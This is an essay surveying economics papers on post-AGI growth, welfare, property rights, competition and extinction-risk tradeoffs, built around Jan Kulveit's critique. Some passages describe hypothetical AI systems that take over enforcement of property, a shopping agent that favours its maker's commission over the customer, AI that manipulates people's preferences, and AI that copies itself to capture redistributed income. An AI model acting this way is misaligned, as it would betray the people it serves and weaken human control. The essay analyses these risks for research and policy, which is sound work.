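Economists can model a world in which people build workers and still assume that people own those workers and enjoy what they produce. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argues that such assumptions matter more than the mathematics in papers about advanced AI. Economists reduce the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is choosing what to keep. They usually assume that only people consume, that people's preferences are stable and their own, and that someone enforces property rights. Most papers don't mention these assumptions because they have always been safe.

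In Kulveit's example, an analysis ignores ten questions, and its implicit answer to each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. But this calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and the example supposes that one wrong answer ruins the whole analysis. In practice, a wrong answer may affect only some of the conclusions.

### AI systems that spend

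In a standard growth model, people either consume output or invest it to consume more later, so growth in output eventually raises what people consume. This no longer follows if AI systems own or control capital and spend the income on their own goals.

*The Economics of p(doom)* describes an extreme case, in which an AI runs the whole economy to produce something that people have no use for. Capital then changes each year by

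Y − C† − depreciation,

where C† is whatever the AI wants. The textbook equation is the same, with human consumption in place of C†. The economy can grow just as fast as before, even though people receive nothing and die.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a milder case, in which AI respects human property, and people and AI build up capital in parallel. AI receives a growing share of output and all the benefits of faster growth. In the table, the human part of the economy starts at 95 and grows by 2% a year, while the AI part starts at 5 and grows by 20%.

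| Year | Human part | AI part | GDP | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 116 | 31 | 147 | 6% |
| 20 | 141 | 192 | 333 | 12% |
| 30 | 172 | 1,187 | 1,359 | 18% |

After 30 years, GDP is nearly 14 times as high, but people are only 1.8 times as rich, the same as they would have been with ordinary growth.

AI systems could use up resources that would otherwise go to people, even if governments barred them from owning property, because a company run entirely by AI could spend money in much the same way as an AI owner. Catalini and colleagues model the resources that AI agents use up as a leak from the economy. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while the agents' use of it rises from 5 to 120, the amount left for people falls from 95 to 80. Official statistics would hide part of this loss, because a new data centre counts as investment in GDP whatever it is for.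 In a better case, output grows fast enough to cover the agents' use and still leave people with much more.

Spending by AI systems would also weaken one argument against explosive growth. Moll and Imas doubt that firms would find enough customers to justify investing that fast, but machines could be customers too.

### Preferences that AI can change

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and treat what people buy as evidence of what is good for them. This lets them interpret the first welfare theorem as a case for markets. The theorem is that if markets are competitive and everything that matters has a price, nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off.

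Kulveit compares people dealing with a far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with adults. Parents can change what a child wants by force, but they more often do it by pointing out consequences or showing the child something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests adults might need similar protection. One reader replied that liberal societies already restrict some things that hijack people's preferences, such as addictive products, and otherwise mostly leave people free to choose.

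*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) works out what this does to the theorem. An AI can be a tool, or it can be a delegate, which chooses on someone's behalf and may have a different objective. Suppose a shopping agent compares two phone contracts at the same price. The first is worth $100 to the customer, and the second is worth $70 but pays the agent's maker a $50 commission. If the agent counts the commission as well as the customer's benefit, it picks the second contract, which is worth $30 less to the customer, even though the phone companies compete and nobody hides a price.

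Perrier proves that the theorem still holds if prices or rules take care of every such gap, along with manipulation and people's rights. The proof is the usual one applied to a longer list of goods. The hard part is meeting these conditions, and the proof gives no reason to expect that real markets will. Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on whose welfare counts. An outcome that is efficient when only people count may be wasteful if some AI systems count too.

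Economists rely on the second welfare theorem when they recommend that governments redistribute money and leave the rest to markets. A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), argues that this approach may fail when AI systems can copy or rewrite themselves. If a country divides its income equally among 100 people and one AI that the law treats as a person, the people receive about 99% of the income. If the AI then makes 899 copies of itself and each copy also gets an equal share, the people's share falls to 10%.

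Changing people's preferences could also change growth. If AI advertising persuaded people in the earlier AK economy to invest a tenth of output instead of a fifth, growth would stop. People also may not keep paying for human teachers and nurses, because sellers of machines would profit from changing their preference for humans.

### Who enforces ownership?

In a growth model, the owner of a machine collects what it earns and still owns it next year. This gives people a reason to invest and lets economists work out who receives the income once labour's share has fallen. Kulveit points out that a property right is often just a row in a database kept by a government or a company. It is worth something only as long as the state is able and willing to enforce it, and many governments in history have been unable or unwilling to do so.

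Long-run forecasts about wealth are very sensitive to the risk of losing property. If the thriftier family in the last section had a 5% chance each year of losing everything, it would have only an 8% chance of still owning its fortune after 50 years. Anyone who predicts that today's shareholders will own most of the wealth in 50 years is therefore also predicting that politics will leave their property intact for that long.

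Full automation could make property less secure. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and makes existing powers stronger and harder to remove. A government that gets its taxes from data centres instead of wages depends less on healthy, educated workers and more on electricity. Even if capital matters more than ever, not every owner is necessarily safe, because someone with a few shares in a pension fund owns property but has no power.

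*The Economics of p(doom)* argues that a singularity requires an AI takeover. Full automation would include managing companies, governing and commanding armies. If people keep doing these tasks, their slow decisions limit growth. If they hand the tasks to AI, they also hand over the means of enforcing their property rights. On this argument, an economist can't assume both full automation and secure human ownership.

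That is a good objection to models that assume both without comment, but it exaggerates how stark the choice is. People could keep a veto over a few major decisions and leave millions of smaller ones to machines, which might slow growth only a little. But they might not be able to use the veto against systems that understood the economy far better than they did, and no growth model includes that possibility.

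### A few owners of computing power

Most results in growth theory also assume competition. Competition pushes the price of computing power down to the cost of producing it, so customers receive the benefit when machines get cheaper. It also makes firms pay workers what they add to output.

Competition could weaken as AI spreads. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Korinek and Vipra on how economies of scale, from chips to finished models, could concentrate the industry in a few firms. It also cites an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Kulveit adds that models of competition depend on counting the competitors, which is hard when AI systems can copy themselves and merge. Ten shops that use the same pricing system, for instance, may act as a single competitor.

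The farmer in the earlier example could rent a robot for $1 an hour, so he would pay a berry picker at most 67 cents. If one company controls all the robots and charges $5, the most he would pay the picker rises to $3.33. But if robot time is the only cost of growing and picking berries, the price of berries also rises fivefold, so the picker can't buy any more of them. The main change is that the company keeps $4 of every $5 as pure profit. It may also hold back production to keep the price high, which would slow growth.

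The price of AI has fallen rapidly so far, which suggests that developers have passed much of their cost savings on to customers. This is reassuring about the market for models, but less so about chips and data centres, which are far more expensive to build and where one reader of Kulveit's essay expects market power to be greatest.

### Which predictions survive?

In the best reply to Kulveit, another reader asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail once AI systems can consume or influence what people want. The reader said that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share didn't seem to fail in that case. Kulveit preferred not to dissect individual papers, but gave the central assumptions of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding, and those of Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* roughly 1 in 100.

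Labour's share is the fraction of total output paid as wages, so it doesn't depend on who receives the rest or what they spend it on. For example, Restrepo's result that the share goes to zero holds whether people, a single company or AI systems own the computers.

The prediction of fast growth also still holds, but under more conditions. Someone has to keep investing, though the investor needn't be a person. In the AK economy above, AIs that own capital and have little interest in consumption might invest 90% of output, and growth would be 40% a year instead of 5%. Insecure property, market power or a preference for consumption could slow growth, but none of them would make the economy depend on human labour again.

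The reply doesn't work for predictions about who benefits. Trammell and Patel's forecast of how wealth will be distributed depends on property staying secure for generations. The prediction that average incomes will rise depends on people owning the machines or having some other right to what they produce. But Kulveit's criticism seems misplaced for Acemoglu's estimate, which covers only ten years in which people use AI as a tool.

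### Measuring welfare when prices collapse

Even if people receive all of the output, GDP may be a poor measure of how much better off they are. Suppose a patient pays for two medical consultations a year at $100 each. AI then makes consultations free, and the patient has ten. If the value of each extra consultation declines steadily from $100 to nothing, the patient is about $600 better off, because they save $200 and gain eight more consultations worth $50 each on average. Statisticians would measure the increase in output as $800 if they valued the extra consultations at the old price, and as zero if they used the new one.

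GDP leaves out free goods, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed GDP-B, an extended version that includes them. They use experiments to measure how much people would have to be paid to give these goods up. But if an app made people dependent on it, they would demand more money to give it up, so the app would appear more valuable. GDP also counts some things that people would rather not need, such as repairs after a cyberattack.

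O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that more production uses more energy and materials. If AI halved the energy needed for each product but production rose tenfold, energy use would still rise fivefold, so they propose limits on resource use itself. They are less convincing when they say that an economy devoted to growth would train AI to pursue growth too. Developers train models to predict text and complete particular tasks, not to raise GDP.

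*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, which Keyun Ruan of Harvard published in August 2026, would keep GDP as a measure of production but stop treating it as a measure of progress. Ruan defines value as the lasting difference that something makes to people's ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise, taking account of who gains and of social and environmental limits. National accounts would have five layers:

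1. GDP and the other conventional accounts.
2. A profile of how people are doing in health, finances, relationships and other areas.
3. A record of who gains and loses, and whether anyone has fallen below a basic minimum.
4. An account of how far AI's output has improved people's lives.
5. A balance sheet of risks and of assets such as trust, knowledge and nature.

No gain in one area could make up for pushing someone below the minimum in another. Engagement with an app would count as a benefit only if people had real alternatives and could leave.

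In some of the cases above, Ruan's accounts would correctly show that people had gained nothing from the AI part of the economy, but so would a plain figure for human consumption. They have a clearer advantage over GDP-B when AI changes what people want, because they don't rely on what people are willing to pay.

Ruan's example is too easy a test of the theory. Two firms install the same AI and halve the hours of work needed. One lays people off and gives the profits to shareholders, while the other shares the gains, shortens working hours and retrains its staff. The second firm does better in every respect except the initial cost, so it would rank higher under almost any theory of welfare. A harder test would be an AI that cures a common disease but leaves a tenth of workers without a meaningful job. Ruan deliberately offers no equations or fixed weights and leaves such choices to democratic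 decision. That is reasonable as ethics, but the theory then can't settle this case. It also can't predict wages, prices or growth.

The minimum standards are also hard to apply to risk. Almost any major technology might kill someone, so forbidding every such risk would forbid nearly everything. If the standards allow small risks, someone has to decide how small a risk is acceptable.

### Growth that could end in extinction

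Charles Jones tackles that question for the largest risk of all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. How long should people run it? To keep the calculation simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then live at the new level for ever. People should stop when

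value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so the left-hand side rises and eventually reaches 10.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.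 If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, even with γ at 1.

The figures are averages, and poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for more than 11 years.

With γ at 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. If death counts as 0 and the average American's life today as 6, infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only to 7. A singularity would therefore be worth at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, even if the alternative were no growth. Ordinary growth would provide some of the same benefit without that risk, so Jones calculates that the acceptable risk falls by half, to about 7%. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in his fuller model.

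| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Jones considers values of γ above 1 more plausible, partly because at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. When γ is above 1, the difference between 10% growth and a singularity hardly matters. Longer lives matter much more because their value doesn't fall as people get richer. People care about their total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI.

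If γ is 2 and people care much more about the distant future, the acceptable risk in the last column rises from 30% to 91%. Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see a great difference between the two. Anyone who does should accept less risk than the table shows.

*The Economics of p(doom)* is far more cautious, finding that people should accept a risk of at most 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. (The text gives 0.0028%, apparently because a percent sign was added to the table's 0.0028.) But this result comes mostly from how the paper values life. Its figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, as Jones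 assumes, and nothing else changed, the acceptable risk would be about 16%.

The paper gives a better reason for caution when it stops treating AI risk as a one-off gamble. An AI might seem safe at first and cause a disaster decades later, or the danger might grow with the economy. In one version of the model, the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, and growing four times as fast halves humanity's expected survival time. Faster growth is then partly harmful, which is impossible in a model without catastrophes.

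In slides from October 2025, Jones also estimates how much is worth spending to make AI safer. US policymakers typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year for two decades. That is an upper limit, because spending might not remove the risk. Even so, he thinks spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion, is easy to justify. AI companies are unlikely to spend that much on their own, since they are racing each other and would bear only a small part of the harm. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money to subsidise safety.
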